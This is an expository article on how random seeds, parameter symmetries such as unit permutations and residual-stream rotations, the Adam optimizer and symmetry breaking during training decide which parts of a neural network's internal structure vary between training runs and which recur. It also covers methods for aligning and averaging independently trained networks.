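# How much of a neural network's internal organization is decided by random initialization

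## What is random in training, and what "the same network" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them a little at a time until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Repeating the process with new random numbers produces a second network, which usually performs about as well as the first. It is much harder to tell whether the two also work the same way inside.

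Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers of one design on the ImageNet photo collection, each from its own random starting point. The four got 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84 percent of the validation images right, so on the score alone they are interchangeable. Weight by weight, such networks seem to have nothing to do with each other. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

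$$\cos(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\frac{\theta_1^\top\theta_2}{\lVert\theta_1\rVert\,\lVert\theta_2\rVert},$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two networks' weights written out as long lists. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated, because the positive and negative products cancel. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, described the weights of networks from two initializations as "essentially orthogonal", that is, with a cosine of about zero. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, went layer by layer through two copies of VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. The highest cosine in any layer was 0.072, and 13 of the 16 layers came in below 0.02.

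They also had an accidental control. An older, publicly released training script always started its random number generator from the same value unless the user changed it, so people who ran it twice got two networks with identical starting weights. Only the random cropping and flipping of the images differed. The layers of two such networks had cosines between 0.45 and 0.98, so two long training runs can end up with related weights. The weights were unrelated when the generator's starting value changed, but that value normally determines both the initial weights and the order of the data, and the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered.

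### How a network computes and learns

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer is a set of units that receive the same inputs, and in a simple layered network, one layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. A layer's representation is the matrix of its activations over many inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit.

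Training needs a loss, a number that says how wrong the network's outputs are. The procedure draws initial weights $\theta_0$, usually from a distribution centred on zero whose width depends on the size of the layer. It then takes a small batch of training examples, computes the loss on them, and works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which the loss rises. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the other way,

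$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step, and goes on to the next batch. Nothing in this procedure aims at a particular set of weights. It pushes the loss down from wherever it happens to start, and a great many settings of the weights have the same low loss.

The transformer, the design behind current language models, differs from a plain stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it carries along one vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from that vector and adds something back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

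$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part consists of several parallel attention heads, which mostly move information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. The stream at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

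This design affects what can be compared. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, so a single unit can be meaningful on its own. No operation singles out individual coordinates of the residual stream in this way, so it makes more sense to look for meaning there in directions, which need not line up with the coordinates.

### Where the randomness comes in

The initial weights are the best-known source of randomness in a training run. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list several others. Training code shuffles the examples, so their order differs between runs. For images, it often applies augmentation, using random crops and mirror flips to get more varied examples from the same dataset. Many networks also train with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network doesn't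 rely too heavily on any of them.

Computer arithmetic can also introduce randomness. Computers round nearly every result, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A graphics processor splits a long sum into thousands of pieces, and for some operations the order in which it combines them changes from one run to the next. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. That is tiny, but a training run contains an enormous number of these operations, each feeding into the next.

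Engineers can remove this noise, but training then runs more slowly. Summers and Dinneen report that the deterministic setting reduced speed by roughly 15% in the library they tested. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end, so determinism is no longer limited to small experiments. Even a deterministic run may give different results on another model of chip. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run that outsiders can audit step by step, therefore distinguishes determinism (the same machine gives the same result every time) from bitwise reproducibility (different machines agree to the last bit).

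Except for the arithmetic, all these ingredients come from a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. One seed often fixes all of them, so a "different seed" can change more than the initialization. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a release of 25 training runs of the language model BERT, varied the initial weights and the order of the examples together. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) did the same with 278 small transformers. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a release of language models trained with multiple seeds, the seed even changes how documents are packed into training sequences, so two runs never train on quite the same sequences. A difference between seeds in any of these collections may come from the initial weights,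 the data order, or both.

To separate the causes, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) gives initialization, data order and augmentation their own seeds, then varies one while holding the other two fixed. If only the order seed changes, for instance, the network sees the same altered images in a new sequence. Summers and Dinneen use the same design with 100 runs per condition, but they can only turn the variation from hardware arithmetic on or off, since it can't be seeded. Because of this variation, repeating a run from the same seed doesn't guarantee the same network. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports runs that still disagreed on some predictions after the experimenters had fixed every random choice in the software. The disagreement fell to zero on an ordinary CPU, where they could also remove the hardware noise.

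### Levels of agreement

Two networks can be "the same" in at least six senses, and much of the apparent conflict in this literature comes from mixing them up. The table lists them roughly from strictest to loosest.

| Level | What has to match | How two networks can match here and differ one row up |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight, position by position | |
| Units | Each unit has a partner that responds to the same inputs | The same units sit in a different order |
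| Span | Each unit's activation is a weighted sum of the other network's units | One network has units for *x* and *y*, the other for *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* |
| Geometry | Inputs that lie close together in one layer lie close together in the other | The strong directions agree, while some weak ones carry different information |
| Algorithm | The same steps lead from input to output | Both count open brackets, but one stores the count along a line and the other along a curve |
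| Behaviour | The same inputs give the same outputs | One adds numbers by carrying digits, the other looks up stored sums |

Matching geometry exactly is a stricter requirement than matching span. If all the distances between inputs are the same in two layers, the layers differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift, so their spans also match (up to a constant). In practice, though, researchers require only roughly the same pattern of near and far, and then neither level implies the other. For example, a layer with units *x* and 10*y* has the same span as one with *x* and *y* but quite different distances.

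Li and colleagues concluded that their four classifiers shared low-dimensional subspaces but not the individual units that spanned them. They suggested that one network might use six units to cover a range of face-like patterns where another uses five, which would make a one-to-one pairing of those units impossible. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a later summary of such work, likewise reports that the subspaces line up across runs, although the same input gets different coordinates in each run.

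The loosest sense of "the same network" is that two networks behave alike, and even that is a matter of degree. Two networks can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so Fort and colleagues also count the fraction of inputs on which the two predict different labels. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) did this for pairs of networks that had different training histories and then went through the same final stage. Their accuracies ended at 98.6 and 98.5 percent, but the networks disagreed on 2.7 percent of predictions, and a score for the difference between their internal representations stayed clearly above zero. Yang and Park's transformers learned about cities from statements about their relative positions. The transformers' losses finished within 5 percent of each other, but they arranged the cities differently in their internal representations.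 *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, sorts the available measures into functional ones, which compare outputs, and representational ones, which compare activations, and warns that each kind gives only a partial view.

The algorithm level is the hardest to define. Researchers usually describe an algorithm inside a network as a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and the connections between them that together do one job. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five kinds of correspondence that could make circuits in two networks the same. Their parts might perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. For example, if two networks each have an attention head that attends to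 the previous token, but it is in layer 3 of one and layer 5 of the other, the heads correspond in function but not in depth.

Contingent structure is whatever changes inside a network when we repeat the training run and change only its random choices. Shared structure is whatever recurs across such runs, once we have said which relabellings don't count as differences. Whether a feature is contingent or shared can depend on how specifically we describe it. For example, it is almost certainly contingent that unit 212 of layer 5 responds to fur, because nothing ties fur to that number, but the fact that some unit in layer 5 responds to fur could well be shared.

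The distinction matters to anyone who studies the internals of one model and wants to draw conclusions about others. Trott treats a trained model, determined by its architecture, initial weights and data, as a single draw from a population. Most studies of model internals examine one or a few models and state conclusions about the population. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms, from strong universality, in which their representations also converge. They find less support for the strong form, and warn that if only the weak form holds, even a complete account of one model may not apply to another.

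### Features, probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually extract one of a few kinds of object from a network. One is a feature, a direction in activation space that corresponds to one recognizable property of the input, such as the text being in French. The projection $\phi^\top h$ of the activations $h$ onto the direction $\phi$ measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues also count curved shapes as features, but they require that changing a feature also changes the related behaviour. Researchers came to study directions more than single units because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation for this, still a hypothesis for large language models, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions.

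A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations, typically by taking a weighted sum of them. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. A steering vector is a vector that an experimenter adds to the activations while the network runs, to change what the network does. A common way to compute one is to average the activations on prompts that have some property and subtract the average on prompts that lack it.

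Probes and steering vectors start from a property that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need one. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version its encoder turns the activations $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, its decoder rebuilds the activations from them as $\hat h$, and training minimizes

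$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the other penalizes large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. People or other models then look at the inputs that activate each direction most strongly and try to name it.

A feature direction, a linear probe, a steering vector and an SAE dictionary are all written in the coordinates of one layer of one network. There is no reason to expect coordinate 40 of that layer to represent the same thing in a second training run, so none of these objects can be used in another network without translation. An SAE's training is also sensitive to its own random initial weights, so two SAEs trained on the same network can learn different dictionaries.

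## Differences that only relabel the network

Two networks can have weights with a cosine of zero and still compute exactly the same function. The smallest example needs only two hidden units. With $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$, a network can compute the absolute value of a number as

$$|x|=\mathrm{relu}(x)+\mathrm{relu}(-x).$$

The first unit has input weight 1, the second has input weight −1, and both have output weight 1, so the full list of weights is (1, −1, 1, 1). Swapping the two units changes the list to (−1, 1, 1, 1), but the output is still $|x|$ because the network adds the same two terms in the other order. The cosine between the two lists is zero. Their average is (0, 0, 1, 1). In that network both units always receive zero, so the output is zero for every $x$.

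The swap is a parameter symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write the condition as

$$f(g\cdot\theta,\,x)=f(\theta,\,x)\quad\text{for every input }x,$$

where $g\cdot\theta$ stands for the weights after the change $g$. The condition covers inputs that never occur in the data, so agreeing on a test set isn't enough.

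### The main symmetries

The swap generalizes to any hidden layer. Take $f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b)$, where $\sigma$ applies the same nonlinear function to each unit, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. The change is

$$W_1\to PW_1,\qquad b\to Pb,\qquad W_2\to W_2P^\top.$$

Because $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, reordering the units before or after applying it gives the same result, and $P^\top$ then restores the original order. A layer of 512 units has $512!$ orderings, about $10^{1166}$. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a count of $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, while the observable universe has at most $10^{82}$ atoms.

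ReLU units also have a rescaling symmetry. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{relu}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$, so multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its output weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged.

Attention heads have more freedom. A head computes a query $W_Qh$ from one token's vector and a key $W_Kh'$ from another's, and their inner product determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. That score is $h^\top W_Q^\top W_K h'$, which depends only on the product of the two matrices. Any invertible matrix $M$ can therefore go in between:

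$$W_Q\to MW_Q,\qquad W_K\to M^{-\top}W_K.$$

The same transformation works between the matrix that reads out a token's content (the value matrix) and the one that writes the head's output. Heads can also be reordered, like units. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, point out that some ways of encoding token positions restrict which $M$ are allowed.

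The residual stream as a whole can rotate. Let $R$ be a rotation or reflection, and replace every stream vector $h$ by $Rh$. The network's output stays the same if every matrix that reads from the stream first undoes the rotation and every matrix that writes to it applies it:

$$W_{\text{read}}\to W_{\text{read}}R^\top,\qquad W_{\text{write}}\to RW_{\text{write}}.$$

Transformers normalize the stream before each layer reads it. The simplest version, RMSNorm, only sets the vector's length, which a rotation doesn't change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average over the coordinates and rescales each coordinate separately. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) folds those operations into the neighbouring matrices, which makes the same rotations possible.

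Reordering is a discrete symmetry, since two units are either swapped or not. Rescaling, the matrix $M$ and rotations are continuous symmetries, so you can change the weights gradually while the loss stays constant. Connecting some pairs of equivalent networks takes both kinds. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies linear networks, where any invertible matrix can go between two layers. No gradual change that keeps the matrix invertible can turn a positive determinant into a negative one. Swapping two units flips the determinant's sign, which is enough to connect solutions that the continuous symmetry alone cannot.

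### Why a unit's number is a matter of chance

Suppose exactly one unit in a layer of 512 ends up responding to fur. Which one it is depends purely on chance. The initial weights of all the units come from the same distribution, so a starting point $\theta_0$ and its reordered copy $P\theta_0$ are equally likely. Training treats the units alike, too. Reordering doesn't change the loss, so the gradient at the reordered weights is just the reordered gradient, and one step of gradient descent gives

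$$P\theta-\eta\nabla L(P\theta)=P\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)\big).$$

If the two copies see the same batches, they remain reordered copies of each other until training ends. So for every start that makes unit 212 the fur unit, an equally likely start makes unit 7 the fur unit, and each unit's chance is 1 in 512. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) treats this property in general form, for gradient descent and for Adam, the optimizer that trains most language models. It also derives from this property that two units that start with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical, so the random initial values have to supply the first difference between them.

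The argument concerns only the unit's number, not whether every run has a fur unit. It also doesn't apply to every symmetry, and rescaling is an exception. Initialization draws weights of a particular size, so a start with one unit's input weights multiplied by ten is less likely than the original. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) also say that gradient descent tends to balance a unit's input and output weights, so they leave rescaling out of their analysis.

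### Rotations and favoured axes

Rotation isn't a symmetry of a hidden layer with an elementwise nonlinearity. In the absolute-value network, for example, the two units receive $x$ and $-x$. Rotating that pair by 45 degrees gives $\sqrt2\,x$ and 0. After the relu, undoing the rotation gives $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $-\mathrm{relu}(x)$, which add up to zero for every $x$ instead of $|x|$. The nonlinearity therefore distinguishes the units' axes from other directions.

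In the residual stream, the equal-chance argument can apply to directions as it does to units. This requires initial weights whose distribution is the same in every direction, as with independent draws from one bell curve, and an optimizer that treats all directions alike, such as plain gradient descent. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) notes that if two transformers start out differing only by a rotation of the stream, and train on the same data in the same order, they give the same outputs at every step of gradient descent. Under those conditions, every direction in the stream is equally likely to end up marking French text.

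With Adam, the training step depends on the choice of axes, even when that choice makes no difference to the network's output. Adam keeps a running estimate of how large each weight's gradient has been and divides that weight's step by it. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about the same amount, so a gradient of (3, 1) produces a step along (1, 1). If we redraw the axes so that the gradient lies along one of them, the step follows the gradient instead. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam respects reorderings and sign flips of the axes but not general rotations.

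Singh tested this with two transformers that computed the same function at the start and differed only by a rotation between the query and key weights of each head. Under gradient descent they stayed together to within numerical noise. Under Adam they separated at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as a pair that started with a deliberate difference of $10^{-7}$. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices were 56% apart, so the networks now differed by more than a relabelling.

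Signs of this had appeared earlier in language models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million weights and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates took extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, their contributions would spread over all the coordinates, and the values would follow a bell curve. The actual values had far heavier tails, which disappeared when the researchers looked at the same vectors in randomly rotated coordinates. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes didn't remove the heavy tails. The researchers then trained a model that rotated vectors on their way into and out of the stream. The heavy tails appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed, but not in the stream itself. This is evidence against rounding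 error as the cause and suggests that the Adam optimizer is responsible, though the researchers did not consider the question settled. A follow-up on LessWrong, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, takes up their suggestion of comparing Adam with plain gradient descent.

Reordering the coordinates at initialization only reorders the result of training with Adam, so chance should still determine which coordinate becomes extreme, although extreme coordinates can appear in run after run.

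The axes also seem to help Adam. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that a small GPT-2 trains significantly worse when a rotation mixes weights from across the network. However, *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotation did little harm on ResNet50.

### Lining up two networks

If two training runs differ only by a relabelling, it should be possible to find the relabelling and undo it. The usual test is to average the networks afterwards. The loss barrier between them is

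$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\Big],$$

the largest rise in loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights, above the straight line between their losses. When it is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. The two absolute-value networks have zero loss at both ends and a barrier as large as the loss of a network that always answers zero. After one swap, the barrier is gone.

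Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that in sufficiently wide networks, most solutions that gradient descent finds can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They proved this only for a wide, untrained network with one hidden layer. Their main evidence, from more than 3,000 trained networks, was indirect. They found that barriers between independent runs behaved like barriers between random reorderings of a single trained network as width, depth and dataset varied. The conjecture predicts this similarity, but unrelated networks might have equally high barriers, so it's weaker support than finding the reorderings would be.

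Ainsworth and colleagues set out to find them. Their activation matching works one layer at a time:

1. Run the same inputs through networks A and B and record every unit's activations.
2. For each unit in A and each unit in B, multiply their activations input by input and add up the products, which gives a 512-by-512 table of scores for a layer of 512 units.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is a standard assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, and fast exact algorithms exist for it.
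4. Reorder B's units accordingly, along with the weights that lead into and out of them.

Weight matching pairs units whose input and output weights are similar, and it needs no data. The order of a unit's input and output weights depends on the order of the units in the previous and next layers, so no layer can be matched on its own. Finding the best set of orderings is intractable in general once there are several layers. The algorithm therefore picks a layer, finds its best ordering while holding the others fixed, and repeats this with other layers until nothing changes. This takes seconds to a few minutes, but it can stop at a solution far from the best.

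After matching, the barrier between simple networks trained on handwritten digits fell to zero. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the barrier between two ResNets fell to zero only when they were very wide, 16 or 32 times the usual width according to *Mode Combinability* (2023). On ImageNet, matching removed 67% of the barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues also found that matching did not eliminate the barrier early in training. They constructed, by hand rather than by gradient descent, a pair of good solutions that no reordering can connect without a barrier.

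Later work made the conjecture more precise. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates a weak version, in which each pair of networks has some reordering that connects them, from stronger ones. Most experiments measure success on pairs, which doesn't show that a whole collection of networks can share one ordering. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, by Zhan, Li and Wu, analyses how the barrier that remains after reordering depends on width in two-layer ReLU networks.

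### Transformers, and networks without the symmetries

Reordering alone does poorly on transformers, as the list of their symmetries suggests. Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to include rotations of the residual stream, then used gradient descent to adjust the resulting alignment and lower the averaged network's loss. Li and Shen also trained the invertible matrices inside the attention heads, and adjusted both networks instead of holding one fixed. The table gives the loss barriers.

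| Networks | No alignment | Weight matching | Best trained alignment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
| Small GPT-2 | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| Large vision transformers, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 3.74 | not given | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
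| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 8.10 | not given | 1.53 | Li and Shen |

Theus and colleagues trained the small vision transformers with Adam. When they allowed only reorderings of the stream's coordinates, the barrier fell to 0.45 instead of 0. If Adam aligned features neatly with the axes, reordering should have been enough to remove the barrier, so Adam seems to align them only partially.

The figures for the large language models need more caution. The two Pythia models in each pair also differ in their training data, because one trained on a version of the dataset with duplicates removed. Li and Shen also trained the alignment on Wikipedia articles, the same kind of text they tested it on. For the 6.9-billion-weight pair, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) is about 13 at both ends of the line, drops to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, and climbs to 15.7 in the middle.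 Applying a symmetry cannot improve a network, so the dip must come from fitting the mixture to Wikipedia. The loss rises by about 0.48 when measured from the bottom of the dip, compared with 0.18 when measured from the ends. Averaging did more damage to other abilities. An aligned average of two one-billion-weight Pythias answered 64% of a set of science questions correctly, against 84% for an original model.

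Another approach is to build networks that lack the symmetry. One way is to fix some of the weights at random constants, different for each unit but the same in every run, and train only the rest. The units are then no longer interchangeable, so if the equal-chance argument is right, a given unit should tend to get the same role each time, and separate runs should average well without any alignment. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works for some designs and not for others. Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. A unit that doesn't receive a certain pixel can often reconstruct it from the neighbouring pixels, so two units with different fixed weights may still be able to do the same job on every real image. Whether they get the same roles in every run then depends on how large the trainable weights would have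 to be if the roles were swapped. Training tends to assign the roles the same way every time if a swap would require much larger weights, but the assignment is random again if it wouldn't, even though the exact symmetry is gone.

### What alignment leaves over

A parameter symmetry preserves a network's output on every input, so two networks that give different outputs for even one image can't be relabellings of each other. Independently trained networks routinely give different outputs for some images, and no alignment can remove that part of the difference between them.

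Two networks can learn different things and still have no loss barrier between them after alignment. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two ResNets on different parts of CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. One network saw mostly examples of the first 50 classes and the other mostly examples of the last 50. After weight matching, averaging their weights produced a network with a lower test loss than either. If one had been a relabelled copy of the other, perfect alignment would have made them identical, and averaging would have changed nothing.

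A high barrier after alignment is just as hard to interpret, because the search may have missed a good alignment. Weight matching raised the barrier between two 410-million-weight Pythia models from 4.99 to 5.65, but trained alignment lowered it to 0.37. Li and Shen prove that any alignment achieved by moving both networks can also be achieved by moving only one. Yet for the 160-million-weight Pythia models, moving both instead of one lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18, so the one-sided search had missed a better alignment.

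The method may also be searching the wrong set of relabellings. A relu unit in one network can appear in another as two weaker copies that add up to the original. The two networks then compute the same function, but their units can't be paired one to one. Relu networks can also have symmetries that neither reordering nor rescaling captures. Zhao and colleagues give the example of two units with input weight 0, one with bias 0 and the other with bias −1. Both output zero for every input, but no rescaling turns one into the other. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, because nobody can check all the orderings.

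## How training turns small initial differences into specialized parts

Chance decides which unit ends up responding to fur, but that leaves open how the units come to differ at all. Suppose a network with one hidden layer computes $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x)$. On one example, the gradient for unit $j$'s input weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\;a_j\;\sigma'(w_j^\top x)\;x.$$

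The factor $\partial L/\partial f$ is the same for every unit, because they all contribute to one output. The rest of a unit's gradient depends only on the input and the unit's own weights, so units that start out equal stay equal. If all 512 units in a layer start out equal, the layer never computes more than a single unit could. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) describes the case where only some units are equal, in which each equal pair limits training to what a network with one fewer unit could do.

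Random initial weights keep a network's units from staying identical during training, but much smaller differences are enough. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, set almost all the weights of a deep image classifier to zero, so that its units started with identical features. The network still reached high accuracy on standard benchmarks because rounding differences in the graphics processor's arithmetic separated the units. In an earlier version of the work, *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?* (2019), they found that a complete lack of diversity harmed training and that adding a little noise repaired the damage. Training can therefore turn differences in the last digits of a number into differences in what units do.

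### Symmetric states

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, measure how far interchangeable parts have moved apart. Take a group $G$ of parameter symmetries, for instance "change nothing" and "swap units 1 and 2". Apply each one to the weights and average the results:

$$P_G\,\theta=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} g\,\theta.$$

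The weights are in a symmetric state if this averaging leaves them as they were, $P_G\theta=\theta$. Otherwise the symmetry-breaking distance

$$\Delta^G=\lVert\theta-P_G\theta\rVert_2^2$$

gives the size of the departure. For a swap, it is half the squared distance between the two units' weights. For the two-unit network that computes $|x|$, with weights (1, −1, 1, 1), the distance is 2. Its average with the swapped copy always outputs zero, so these two units can only compute an absolute value by breaking the symmetry.

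In their main experiment, Ziyin and colleagues trained a five-layer network with 64 units per layer to imitate another network of the same design, using 300 examples. All weights started near zero, and units were around $10^{-4}$ apart on average. The researchers sorted the first layer's units by the size of their weights, tracked the distance within each of the 63 neighbouring pairs, and counted a pair as separated once its distance passed a threshold. The loss fell in steps with long flat stretches in between, and the drops coincided with pairs separating.

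Some of this agreement follows from the setup. A network of near-identical, near-zero units can't imitate much, so the loss can't drop until some unit grows, and a unit that grows alone also moves away from the others. The experiment can't show whether the separation causes the drop or the growth causes both.

Training can also make units alike again, which Ziyin and colleagues call symmetry restoration. One cause is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Weight decay favors a smaller sum of squared weights, and averaging two units never increases that sum. For example, replacing weights of 3 and 1 with their average, 2 and 2, lowers the sum of squares from 10 to 8. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) proves that with strong enough weight decay, every minimum of the loss is a symmetric state.

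Noise from small batches can have the same effect. Near a symmetric state, each batch roughly multiplies the distance between two units by some factor. If, for example, the factor were 1.6 for half of the batches and 0.5 for the other half, one batch of each kind would multiply the distance by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. The distance would typically shrink by a fifth every two steps, even though the average factor is 1.05. In Ziyin's analysis, units collapse together when the average logarithm of the factor is negative, and a large learning rate makes this more likely.

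### Does symmetry govern learning as a whole?

Ziyin and colleagues propose a much broader hypothesis, that the timing of learning, the complexity of what a network learns and the structure of its representations are all "primarily determined by parameter symmetry breaking and restoration". They extend it to suggest that training noise aligns the representations of separate networks.

Their most direct evidence comes from removing permutation symmetry. An ordinary ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 produces nearly the same late-layer activations for all images of a class, but a version trained without the symmetry kept clear differences within each class. This is stronger evidence than showing that two events happen at the same time, but it concerns only one phenomenon. In addition, a common way to remove symmetries is to build fixed random values into the network, which could have other effects.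 The researchers acknowledge that symmetry may cause these phenomena only in combination with weight decay or noise, and that some of them can occur without symmetry.

Other networks learn while their units barely change. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, calls this the lazy regime. The weights stay so close to their initial values that the network behaves almost like a fixed set of random features with a linear model on top. Such a network can fit its data without amplifying the differences between units. Its internal structure would still depend on chance, but only because training leaves the random initial weights nearly unchanged. The review finds that specialization resembles symmetry breaking in some models, but doesn't claim that this is universal. It also notes that specialization doesn't remove the permutation symmetry of the network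 itself.

Getting stuck at symmetric states doesn't seem to be a general problem. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) found that small, single-output networks without biases sometimes get stuck during training with two units that have equal input weights, but concluded that these traps don't seem to cause any direct problem in realistic settings.

The broad hypothesis is therefore still open, but a much narrower claim is enough to explain why some of a network's structure depends on its random initialization. When units start out nearly alike, training has to make them different, and small initial differences can decide how each one specializes.

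### Why a small lead can decide the outcome

Whether a small lead matters depends on how growth depends on size. Suppose two quantities follow

$$\frac{da}{dt}=a^2,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad a(t)=\frac{a_0}{1-a_0t},$$

and they start at 1.0 and 1.1. At $t=0.9$ they have reached 10 and 110. A lead of 10 percent has become a factor of 11. Under linear growth, $da/dt=a$, both would grow exponentially but the ratio would stay at 1.1 forever. (The squared equation is an illustration and doesn't come from any paper.) Faster-than-linear growth can arise when several weights multiply each other on the way from input to output, because the gradient of each one contains the product of the others. Two equal factors give growth in proportion to size, and three give growth in proportion to its square.

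With weight decay, the same lead can determine whether a quantity grows at all. Under $da/dt=a^2-1.05\,a$, the quantity that starts at 1.1 grows, while the one that starts at 1.0 shrinks toward zero.

Units also affect each other through the error they share. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a unit that happens to be better aligned with the target gets larger updates, which improve its alignment further. As the network's predictions improve, the remaining error shrinks for every unit, so the others receive a weaker signal and weight decay dominates their updates.

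In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) isolates this effect using eight ReLU units that must learn one target feature. The units all start with the same direction and each contribute one eighth of the output. If their weights are also equal, they end up sharing the feature equally. Wang then uses the rescaling symmetry to give one unit a large output weight and small input weights, and the other seven the reverse. This leaves the starting function unchanged, but the one unit now learns the entire feature and the others' contributions fall to zero. The final function is the same in both cases.

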